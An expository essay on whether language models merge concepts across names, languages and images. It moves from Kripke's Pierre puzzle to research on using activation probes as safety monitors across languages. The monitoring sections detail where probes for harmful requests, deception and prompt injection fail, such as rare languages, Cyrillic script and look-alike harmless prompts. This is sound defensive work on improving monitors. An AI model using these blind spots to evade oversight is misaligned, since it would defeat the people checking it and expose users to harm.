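LLaVA-MORE can name the person in a photograph, so it must connect the picture and the name somehow. But it often fails to answer questions about the person from the photograph alone, even when it can answer them from the name. Whether it has one concept of the person or two depends on what counts as one concept. The best-known philosophical example of this problem is about London.

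### Pierre's two cities

Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, describes Pierre, who grows up in France speaking only French. He hears good things about a distant city called Londres and says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without anyone translating it. He now says "London is not pretty". He never takes back the French sentence, because he assumes Londres and London are two different cities.

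Does Pierre believe that London is pretty? We could discount what he says in French, what he says in English, or both, but in each language he is as competent as people whose word we accept. If we accept both statements, he contradicts himself, although he has made no mistake in logic and only lacks a piece of information. Kripke offers no solution. According to *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, the philosopher David Lewis replied that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" and "Pierre believes that London is not pretty" are both true descriptions, but that Pierre believes neither the proposition that London is pretty nor the proposition that it isn't.

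We can study a model without settling what Pierre believes about London. As Kripke points out, we can still list what he would agree to in each language, what he associates with each name and how both names trace back to the same city. Those facts are enough to show why a shared referent does not guarantee a single concept. "London" and "Londres" refer to the same city because of how English and French speakers use them, and nothing in Pierre's mind has to connect the two.

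Without that connection, Pierre can infer less. Suppose he says in French that if New York is pretty, London is too, and in English that London is not pretty. Anyone with a single concept of London would conclude that New York is not pretty. Pierre can't, however good his logic, because he thinks the two premises are about different cities.

Giving him the same facts under both names would not show him that they name one city. He might believe in each language that the city is the capital and contains Buckingham Palace, and still think there are two cities because he supposes that England and Angleterre are different countries, each with its own palace. Two representations can therefore match in every detail and still be separate, much like the word lists that a rotation turns into each other.

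The problem also extends beyond names. McGinn, in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, argues that Pierre could have formed his conflicting opinions from two books or two visits. He could presumably have formed them from two photographs as well.

### A test for sameness

Pierre's case suggests a practical test. Two presentations of an entity count as the same for a model if it goes on to do the same things whichever one it receives, apart from the language of its output.

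The test excludes questions about the name itself, since "Cicero" has six letters and "Tully" has five even though both name the same Roman. Many models choose their words partly at random, so a change of presentation counts only if it changes the output more than rerunning the same prompt does. Researchers can try only some of the tasks a model might perform, so a pass applies only to those tasks.

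*From Form(s) to Meaning* ran an early version of this test on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The model translated or paraphrased a question, then answered both versions separately. The researchers measured how often the two answers agreed, which they called multisense consistency. As a baseline, they asked the identical English question twice. On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, the answers agreed 88.9% of the time when the question was identical and 61.5% when the model had paraphrased it. For example, the model named Brigitte Oertli when asked for the women's bronze medallist of 1988, but Karin Dedler when asked its own paraphrase. Both versions were in English, so the model's answer can change even when the language stays the same.

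This method counts two matching wrong answers as consistent, which is an advantage because shared errors are better evidence of a common source than shared correct answers. A model could have learned a correct answer separately in each language, but it would rarely learn the same mistake separately in both, unless the mistake is a popular misconception that appears in texts in both languages.

New information is a stricter test of whether a model has a single concept than facts from its training data. Two separate copies of a concept could agree on everything the model has read, then differ once it learns something under only one name. Putting the new fact in the prompt is not enough, because the model can translate it while answering. Changing the weights is a better test, and in the weight-editing experiments, most edits made in one script did not carry over to another.

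A model that recalls a fact under one name but not under another fails the test for that fact. But it may not be in Pierre's position. Pierre doesn't know that Londres is London, and he would revise his opinions if someone told him. A model might correctly identify two names as belonging to one person and still recall the person's job under only one of them. It would then have the kind of information Pierre lacks but not use it to answer. The failure shows that the two names are not interchangeable for this task, but researchers still have to find out whether the model failed to recognise the name or failed to retrieve the fact.

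### Two names in one language

Translating a question changes its language, often its script, and the entity's name. Comparing two English names for the same entity isolates the effect of the name. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) collected such names from Wikipedia redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. They asked 13 models about 14,672 facts, changing only the name of the subject.

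Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but said that Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, was an actor. Sometimes the model does better with a name other than the Wikipedia title. It wrongly gave José García Castro's sport as baseball, but correctly answered "soccer" for Pepillo II, another name for the same man. In a preliminary test of Pythia-12B, 23.7% of such pairs of names gave inconsistent results.

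Across the 13 models, aliases and abbreviations affected consistency the most, and changes in spelling, accents or punctuation the least. Initials such as "NYT" were especially hard. Larger models in several families tended to be more consistent, though not for every model or kind of name. The scoring is lenient because it counts a pair of answers as consistent whenever both are wrong, even if they differ.

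Nishida and colleagues also tested whether the models learn about each name separately. If they do, accuracy should depend on how often the name in the question appears in the training text, and mentions of the entity under other names should not help. For ten models with public training data, the researchers counted all mentions of each entity and mentions under the name in the question, then calculated how well each count predicted accuracy with the other held constant. For Pythia-12B and names other than the Wikipedia title, the correlation with accuracy was 0.146 for all mentions and 0.064 for mentions under the name in the question. Text that uses the name David Guetta therefore seems to help a little with questions that call him Jack Back. But a correlation of 0.146 accounts for only about 2% of the variation, and facts about famous people may just be easier to guess.

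As OLMo 2 models get larger, the pattern changes in a direction we would not expect from merging. For the same kind of names, the correlation with all mentions of the entity falls from 0.125 at 1 billion parameters to 0.065 at 32 billion, while the correlation with mentions of the particular name rises from 0.084 to 0.114. The larger models may already know most of the facts about frequently mentioned entities, which would leave unfamiliar names as the main obstacle.

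In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured whether a model's activations at different mentions of the same entity form a separate cluster. They tested five models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, on about 160,000 English sentences. When entities had several names, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation, well above methods that use only the words themselves. Separation was weakest for entities whose names have little spelling in common. For example, Llama 2 7B scored 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also called Taugrés.

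The clusters show that information about who or what a name refers to is available in a small part of the activation by about a fifth of the way through the layers. They don't show that the names have become one representation, because the researchers first reduced each activation to 20 dimensions with a method designed to find the directions that best separate the entities. Any other differences between "Taugrés" and "Saski Baskonia" could remain in the other 4,076 dimensions of Llama 2 7B's activations.

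Sakata and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B when organisations were founded and where they had their headquarters, and its answers were less consistent for organisations whose names differed more. The most common answer for an organisation made up 71% of the answers when the organisation's names were similar, and 39% when they were very different. Each group had 20 organisations, so other differences between the groups, such as how well known the organisations are, could explain part of this.

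No published study appears to have counted the features shared by two names for one entity within a language, let alone at several model sizes. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025), a study of multilingual tests, reports finding no earlier analysis of aliases for the subject of a question. Its example is Tolstoy, whose default Russian name in the database Wikidata puts the surname first and sounds bureaucratic. If a model does worse with that form than with "Leo Tolstoy", the unusual name may be the cause rather than the Russian language.

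### Why London and Londres are an easy case

Frege's example works because the two names carry different information. The Greeks called the evening star Hesperus and the morning star Phosphorus, and astronomers had to discover that they are the same planet. But an English speaker who is told that Londres is London mostly learns a French word. "Londres" and "London" may carry the same information about the city, and *From Form(s) to Meaning* acknowledges that, for Frege, different expressions can share a sense.

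Pierre could still learn something about the city from "Londres is London", but only because he learned English in an unusual way, without being told that the two names refer to the same city. A model's training text contains dictionaries, translations and encyclopedia articles that connect the names. High feature overlap between "London" and "Londres" is therefore good evidence that a model, unlike Pierre, doesn't treat them as names of two cities. But it is weak evidence about names that people had to discover refer to the same thing.

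Representing the names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" identically would be a defect in a model, because it could not distinguish "Hesperus is Phosphorus", which can be news, from "Hesperus is Hesperus". It would also misread reports of what people believe. Kripke describes Tom, who accepts that Tully denounced Catiline but not that Cicero did. To follow a story about Tom, a model has to keep track of which name he has in mind. Frege's theory allows for this because, as Schüle explains, it holds that a name in indirect speech stands for its usual sense instead of the object.

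A good model should therefore treat Hesperus and Phosphorus as interchangeable in a sentence about the planet's orbit, but not in one about what the ancient Greeks believed. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) describes a test for this distinction. Some of its sentence pairs are equivalent, such as "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos". In others, the same swap follows a verb like "believes" and can change the meaning. A probe must use the activations of GPT-2-XL or BERT to distinguish the two kinds of pair. The probe could succeed just by detecting the verb, so the test includes sentences where the correct label depends on whether that verb or another one governs the swapped phrase. Researchers could use similar sentences to compare feature overlap in the two contexts.

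Sakata and colleagues' score would be perfect for a model that gave every mention of an entity exactly the same activation, but they doubt that this would be desirable. In other neural networks, reducing every member of a class to a single point can worsen some kinds of generalisation.

### How language survives sharing

Even where models share content between languages, they don't treat the languages equally. Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs English by default, and Lindsey and colleagues found that producing the French and Chinese words for "large" depends more on additional features for saying a particular word in a particular language. An English opening quotation mark leads to the English word mainly by activating features that suppress a second group of features. Without that suppression, the second group would hold back the English word and promote the word for "large" in languages such as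 French.

*Language Defaults Before Content* examines at which layers the choice of language and the content become available. The researchers looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the activation from a prompt with a different sentence, which could supply the choice of language but not the right content.

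In Gemma-3-4B, copying an activation had almost no effect before layer 15. By layer 16, it switched much of the output to English, and the choice of source sentence made no measurable difference. Copying began to transfer content at layer 17. In a four-option reading test, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17 when the activation came from the same question in another language, but it never exceeded chance when the activation came from a different question. The table shows the layer at which each effect began in three models.

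| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Choice between related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The last column covers pairs such as Swedish and Norwegian, where copying rarely changed the language. The order is less clear in Llama, where the switch to English built up over several layers. Because the researchers changed only the last token, the map shows the layer at which each kind of information becomes usable at that token. The content may exist in earlier layers at other tokens.

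A similar early switch occurred for widely used languages other than English that are written in Latin letters. This may be why Dumas and colleagues could switch a translation to Italian before they could change the word's meaning.

This language signal is hard to find with a feature dictionary. In Gemma, copying whole activations put 76% to 97% of the output into English, but adding or removing features that the researchers had checked by hand left it at 0% to 5%. The signal seems to be spread over many features at those layers. An overlap score records only whether each feature is active, so it could easily miss the signal, and two inputs that look the same by that score might still differ in something that controls the output. The final choice of language may be easier to locate. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports changing the output language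 with a small set of features in the last layers.

The test for sameness makes an exception for the output language, so a model that defaults to English can still pass it. But the English default and the layer map rule out the strongest form of picture (a), in which nothing inside the model indicates the language after the early layers.

### Weighing the three pictures

Landau and Keren (2026) raise a more basic objection to drawing conclusions from overlap. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, they argue that similar activations do not establish what those activations represent. They draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents dogs or badly lit horses, and the person has made no mistake about the horse. Correlation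 alone therefore can't explain why the state means "dog". Many philosophers answer that its meaning depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it.

Landau and Keren direct this argument at claims that separate models converge on one representation of reality, but it also applies within a single model. A feature that is active for London in four languages might represent London, large cities or places with many tourists. Comparing London with Paris narrows the possibilities but still leaves more than one. Interventions are more informative because they show what later layers do with a feature. The test for sameness avoids much of the problem because it can show that a model treats two presentations alike without establishing exactly what they represent to the model.

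Models fail the test for sameness too often for picture (a), one merged concept, to hold in general. They recall some facts in one language but not in another, and some facts about David Guetta under that name but not under his alias, Jack Back. The directions for one concept in images and in text are related but not identical. Larger models do not clearly have fewer such differences, since the overlap between a Serbian sentence and its paraphrase in the other script stayed flat as Gemma-3 grew. The best argument for (a) is that features collected from English text can redirect an answer in Chinese.

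The strongest support for picture (c), parallel representations linked by translation, comes from evidence about factual knowledge. Most edits to a fact in one script do not carry over to another, and models trained on cloned vocabularies learned to translate without merging them. Picture (c) could also explain the swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku if the model translates the inserted English features into Chinese ones in a later layer. The English features would then work without being part of its normal Chinese processing. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the original activity, because most features in the multilingual groups were already active in all three languages before anything was inserted.

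Picture (b), a shared core plus retained information, fits the evidence best, partly because almost any partial overlap could count as a core with something added. The claim is useful only if it specifies what the core contains. For common words such as "small" and "book", the core includes enough of the meaning to produce the right word in several languages. For people and places, it often includes enough to identify the entity but not everything the model has learned about it. Facts about less well-known entities can stay tied to the language or name in which the model learned them.

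## Using a monitor built in one language on another

If a model shares only part of its representation of an entity across languages, a tool that reads its activations may detect the entity by its name in one language and miss it in another. This matters for monitors, which read activations while the model runs and flag signs of problems such as dangerous requests or made-up answers.

One reason to want such monitors is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can reason without writing. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the primary safeguard. Probes are simpler and use less compute. As *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains, a probe reuses what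 the model has already computed, without running a second language model over the text.

### How a probe could carry over to a new language

The simplest monitor is a single labelled feature. Developers pick one with a label such as "political leaders" and raise an alarm whenever it is active. To build a probe, they collect passages with and without the content they want to detect, record the activation **h** for each passage at one layer and position, and fit a weight for every number in it. The weights **w** and a constant b give each new passage a score:

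score = **w** · **h** + b

The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

In the simplest version of picture (b), a shared core plus retained information, each activation is the sum of a content part and a language part. The score then splits in the same way:

score = **w** · **h**(content) + **w** · **h**(language) + b

A passage and its Russian translation have the same first term. The second term is one fixed amount for all English passages and another for all Russian ones. An English-trained probe would therefore rank Russian passages correctly, but their scores could all be too high or too low for the English threshold. Suppose English passages score about 10 with the content and about 0 without it, so the developers set the threshold at 5. If scores are 6 lower in Russian, passages with the content average about 4 and those without it about −6. The probe still separates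 the two groups but misses most of the passages it should catch. Using a threshold of −1 for Russian would fix this.

A new threshold helps much less if the content part is weaker in the other language, because the two groups are then closer together and may overlap. If the model represents the languages separately, as in picture (c), weights fitted to English may be useless on Russian activations. Researchers therefore have to test both whether the probe still ranks passages correctly and whether its threshold still works.

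### How well probes rank passages in a new language

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random passage with the content scores higher than a random passage without it. Perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, so AUROC can't reveal a badly placed threshold.

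Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, found that a probe transferred strongly between English and Chinese. They studied models that act as agents and read emails, web pages and other material through software tools. The probe uses Qwen3-8B's activation just before the model starts its reply to detect whether the latest material contains planted instructions. The researchers tested it on kinds of tasks and planted instructions absent from its training data, and built a Chinese copy of the whole experiment with the same structure.

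| Training language | AUROC in English | AUROC in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| Chinese | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.972 | 0.981 |

The English-trained probe scores 0.036 below the Chinese-trained one in Chinese, and the Chinese-trained probe scores only 0.022 below the English-trained one in English. Much of what these probes detect must be common to the two languages. But this is a favourable pair, because Qwen comes from a Chinese company and was presumably trained on a lot of text in both. The researchers also used the layer with the best test result, which makes the scores slightly optimistic.

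A fall in AUROC from 0.976 to 0.940 may still matter, because monitors with similar AUROCs can miss very different numbers of cases. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a probe for deceptive answers with an AUROC of 0.963. It catches 86.7% of deceptive answers at a threshold that falsely flags 1% of ordinary ones. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, cite a text-screening model with an AUROC of 0.939 that catches only 30.4% of harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate.

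Probes for grammaticality transfer less well. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes to distinguish normal English sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They then tested the probes on real grammatical errors in six other languages. With Gemma 2 9B, AUROC ranged from 0.65 in Russian to 0.83 in Swedish. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored between 0.57 and 0.68. Each language had its own test, so the differences in score may partly reflect how hard the tests were. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well than the English ones.

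These scores would be far too low for a monitor, but grammar is a demanding test because its rules differ between languages, while a dangerous request is dangerous in any language. The probes still usually did better than the probability the model assigned to each sentence. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe, the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and also found that grammaticality carries over between languages to some degree.

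A probe can score poorly in a new language because it never worked in its original language, rather than because transfer failed. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained a probe for subject–verb agreement in each of 17 languages, using the multilingual model XGLM-1.7B, and tested each probe on all the other languages. The more two languages differed in syntax, the worse the transfer, with a correlation of −0.66. But four of the probes did no better than guessing even in the language they were trained on (37.5% accuracy in Hindi, 43.3% in Urdu, 49.3% in Turkish and 49.7% in Arabic).

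Those four languages are also among the five most distant from the rest. Without them, the correlation weakened to −0.47. Rahbar points out that dropping them also narrows the range of distances, which can weaken a correlation by itself, so we can't tell from the data how much of the trend comes from the failed probes. A shortage of training examples probably didn't cause the failures, because nearly all the probes had 180 examples and the Basque probe reached 75.5% with only 163.

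### English safety probes in languages with little training text

Three studies of probes for harmful requests seem to disagree about how well they work in languages that are rare on the web. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, are the most pessimistic. They translated harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they subtracted the average activation for safe English prompts from the average for harmful ones. This difference is a direction, **r**(English). They calculated the same difference in each African language and measured how much of the English one it retained:

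share retained = [**r**(English) · **r**(other language)] / [**r**(English) · **r**(English)]

A language would score 100% if harmful content changed the activations in exactly the same way. Of 12 combinations of model and language, 11 scored below 10%, six of them negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Prompts that native speakers had rewritten to suit local culture gave almost the same directions as the literal translations, so literal translation was not the main problem.

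Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) reported more encouraging detection results in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They calculated a single harmfulness direction from ten widely used languages and used it to score prompts in 23 languages. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them. But harmful prompts scored lower in the six rarest languages, including Amharic and Swahili, so thresholds set on widely used languages often worked poorly there. One or two harmful prompts and one or two harmless ones in the target language were often enough to find a better threshold.

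The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The share retained depends on the size of the gap between harmful and safe prompts, while AUROC also depends on how much scores vary within each group. A gap a tenth as large as in English can still separate the groups if the scores vary little, although the English threshold would then miss nearly all the harmful prompts. The negative shares are harder to reconcile with a high AUROC, because they mean that harmful prompts score lower on average than safe ones along the English direction. Oppong and colleagues calculated their direction from English alone, took these figures from layer 16 in every model and used different prompts from the other study. Any of these choices could have contributed to the disagreement.

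The choice of harmless prompts can also change the result. Balani and Panda trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. In the easy test, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions that looked nothing like the harmful prompts. In the hard test, they looked similar, the way a question about killing a computer process resembles one about killing a person. The table shows some AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B.

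| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A probe can pass the easy test by recognising style or topic. Aziz and colleagues used the easy kind of harmless prompt, so their high scores don't show that the probe could separate harmful prompts from similar-looking harmless ones. In the hard test, the Qwen probe was little better than guessing in Amharic, and the result was nearly the same for a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B.

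Bad translations could explain part of the drop. To check, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. The match was about equally close for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, but AUROC fell by 0.208 between the two tests in Telugu and by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Translation quality is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the measure counts matching strings of letters, so a prompt could easily score well even if translation had lost the one word that made it harmless.

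The layers also differed, because Balani and Panda read each probe at the layer that worked best in English, which was layer 13 of 28 for the easy test and layer 23 for the hard one. If later layers depend more on the language, the change of layer may explain some of the drop, and an earlier layer might work better for Amharic.

### How often labelled features miss

Karne provides evidence that later layers are riskier. The miss rates for features with content labels, such as "Olympic athletes", measure how often those features failed to respond to another version of a sentence that had activated them in both English and Russian.

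At layer 53 of 62 in Gemma-3-27B, the features missed 7.3% of the English paraphrases, 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. The table gives the miss rates at four layers as misses per 1,000 passages in which the feature should be active.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
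| 16 | 148 | 166 | 208 | 213 |
| 31 | 92 | 137 | 204 | 226 |
| 40 | 91 | 156 | 222 | 259 |
| 53 | 73 | 154 | 256 | 346 |

(Claude Sonnet wrote the labels for these features. The comparison across model sizes used Gemini's labels and therefore a slightly different set of features, which is why its figures for the largest model differ a little.)

Misses on English text halve between layers 16 and 53, while misses on Serbian text in Cyrillic rise by more than half. The Latin and Cyrillic versions of the Serbian text differ only in their letters. Their miss rates are almost equal at layer 16, but by layer 53 Cyrillic has 90 more misses per 1,000. The 1B and 12B models show the same ordering, and the gap between the two scripts also grows with depth in both.

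A feature's label doesn't show which languages or scripts the feature will miss. One feature labelled "political leaders" was active for the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about a leader called Hu, but not for the Serbian Cyrillic version. Some features fail on Serbian Latin instead, such as one labelled "diseases and conditions" that missed only the Serbian Latin version of a sentence. Karne's way of selecting features probably exaggerates the gap between Serbian and the other two languages, but not the gap between the two Serbian scripts.

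These are miss rates for single features, and a whole monitor could do better for several reasons. Karne looked only at the last token of each sentence, while a monitor can check every token. A more general feature may respond when a specific one doesn't. A monitor can also combine features. If two features each missed 34.6% of Cyrillic passages independently, together they would miss only 12% (0.346 × 0.346). But they would probably miss many of the same passages, since both work poorly on the same script, so the combined rate would be between 12% and 34.6%.

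A monitor could also do worse, because Karne counts a feature as active even when it barely passes its own threshold, and a monitor may need a higher threshold to avoid false alarms. A miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a feature active for every text would have a miss rate of zero and still be useless.

### Training on several languages

Developers can reduce these problems by training the monitor on more than one language. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) tested this with probes that predict, before a model starts to answer, whether it will solve a mathematics problem. They trained one probe on 2,100 English examples and another on the same number spread over ten languages. For comparison, they trained a probe in each test language. The table gives the averages for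 Qwen3-4B over the nine languages other than English. The last column shows how far the predicted probabilities of success were from the actual success rates, in percentage points.

| Training data | AUROC | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.729 | 12.5 |
| Ten languages | 0.741 | 4.3 |
| Test language | 0.758 | 3.1 |

The English-trained probe ranks problems almost as well as the others, but its probabilities are much less accurate, as we would expect if a new language shifts the scores. Adjusting its scores with a single correction for all languages only reduced the error from 12.5 to 9.9 points, presumably because each language shifts the scores by a different amount.

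Mixed training improved AUROC and reduced the error for all eight model configurations, without more examples in total. These averages leave out English, so they don't show whether the mixed probe did worse on English. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, adding Chinese data lowered the English AUROC by only 0.003.

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports larger losses and a similar recovery. On questions about capitals, the AUROC of hallucination detectors trained only on English fell by more than 19% in German, 26% in Bengali, 29% in Hindi and 34% in Urdu. Detectors trained on all the languages together came within three points of those trained on the test language.

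### A procedure for testing a monitor

The following steps would reveal most of these weaknesses before developers rely on a monitor in a new language.

1. Build matched test sets. Developers need the same passages in every language and script, checked by native speakers, along with harmless passages that closely resemble the ones the monitor should catch. To test a monitor for London, they would include Londres, Лондон and photographs of the city, as well as similar passages and pictures of Paris. All versions of a passage must stay together in either the training data or the test data, as in Paganelli and colleagues' experiment. Otherwise, the test may contain translations of passages that the probe has already learned. Some passages should come from native speakers rather than translators, since people may express the same thing differently.
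2. Train a reference probe in each language. If it works and the English-trained one doesn't, the problem is transfer. If both fail, as for Hindi in Rahbar's study, developers should first look for a better layer, position or set of examples.
3. Measure miss rates at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 1%. They should do this first with the English threshold, recording how often it raises false alarms in the new language, and then with a threshold set on harmless passages in that language. If only the English threshold works badly, a separate threshold for the language is enough. If both do, the probe can't separate the two groups well. Rare false alarms take many passages to measure. Ten false alarms in 1,000 harmless passages are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.
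4. Choose the layer using every language. The best layer for English may be a poor one for Amharic. Developers could choose the layer with the lowest miss rate in the weakest language, using data they keep separate from the final test.
5. Add training examples from the languages in which the monitor misses most, then repeat the measurements in all of them, including English.
6. Repeat the tests for each new version of the model. A probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model, and retraining can change what those numbers mean. Even within the Qwen3.5 family, Dong and colleagues found the best layer at 7 of 24 in the 2B model, 2 of 32 in the 9B model and 18 of 64 in the 27B model.

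Developers should also report each language and script separately. On Balani and Panda's hard test, the Qwen probe's average AUROC over the nine languages other than English is 0.88, even though Amharic is at 0.56. An average over real use can hide even more, because rare languages contribute so few passages. Suppose a monitor receives 10,000 passages that should raise an alarm:

| Language | Passages | Missed | Miss rate |
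|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 450 | 5% |
| Russian | 900 | 72 | 8% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 582 | 5.8% |

The overall miss rate looks close to the English one. Even if the monitor missed all 100 Serbian passages, the overall rate would be only 6.2%. If an update removed 50 of the English misses but added 20 Serbian ones, the overall rate would improve to 5.5%, while the Serbian rate would worsen from 60% to 80%.

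### When a monitor needs to know which name

Complete merging would solve the coverage problem, but it would also prevent probes from distinguishing the merged names. If two names led to exactly the same activation, every probe would give them the same score, whatever data it was trained on, because the score depends only on the activation.

Suppose a novelist publishes under a pseudonym, and developers want to detect when a model identifies her. If the pseudonym and her real name produced identical activations, a monitor could not tell whether the model was representing her as the author of the novels or under her own name. A monitor that tracks the beliefs a model attributes to someone would have a similar problem with cases like Kripke's Tom, who accepts a claim about Tully but not about Cicero, although both names refer to the same man.

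Developers can read a person's name if it appears in the prompt, but that doesn't help if the model represents someone whom neither the user nor the model has named in writing.

Current models retain a good deal of information about the language and name used for an entity, so a probe can often detect it. But a monitor can miss this information even when the model keeps it, because training on many languages rewards a probe for giving every version of a passage the same score. Developers who need to know both the entity and how the model is representing it should train a second probe to distinguish the names, languages or descriptions. They can test it on the same matched passages, which differ only in presentation.
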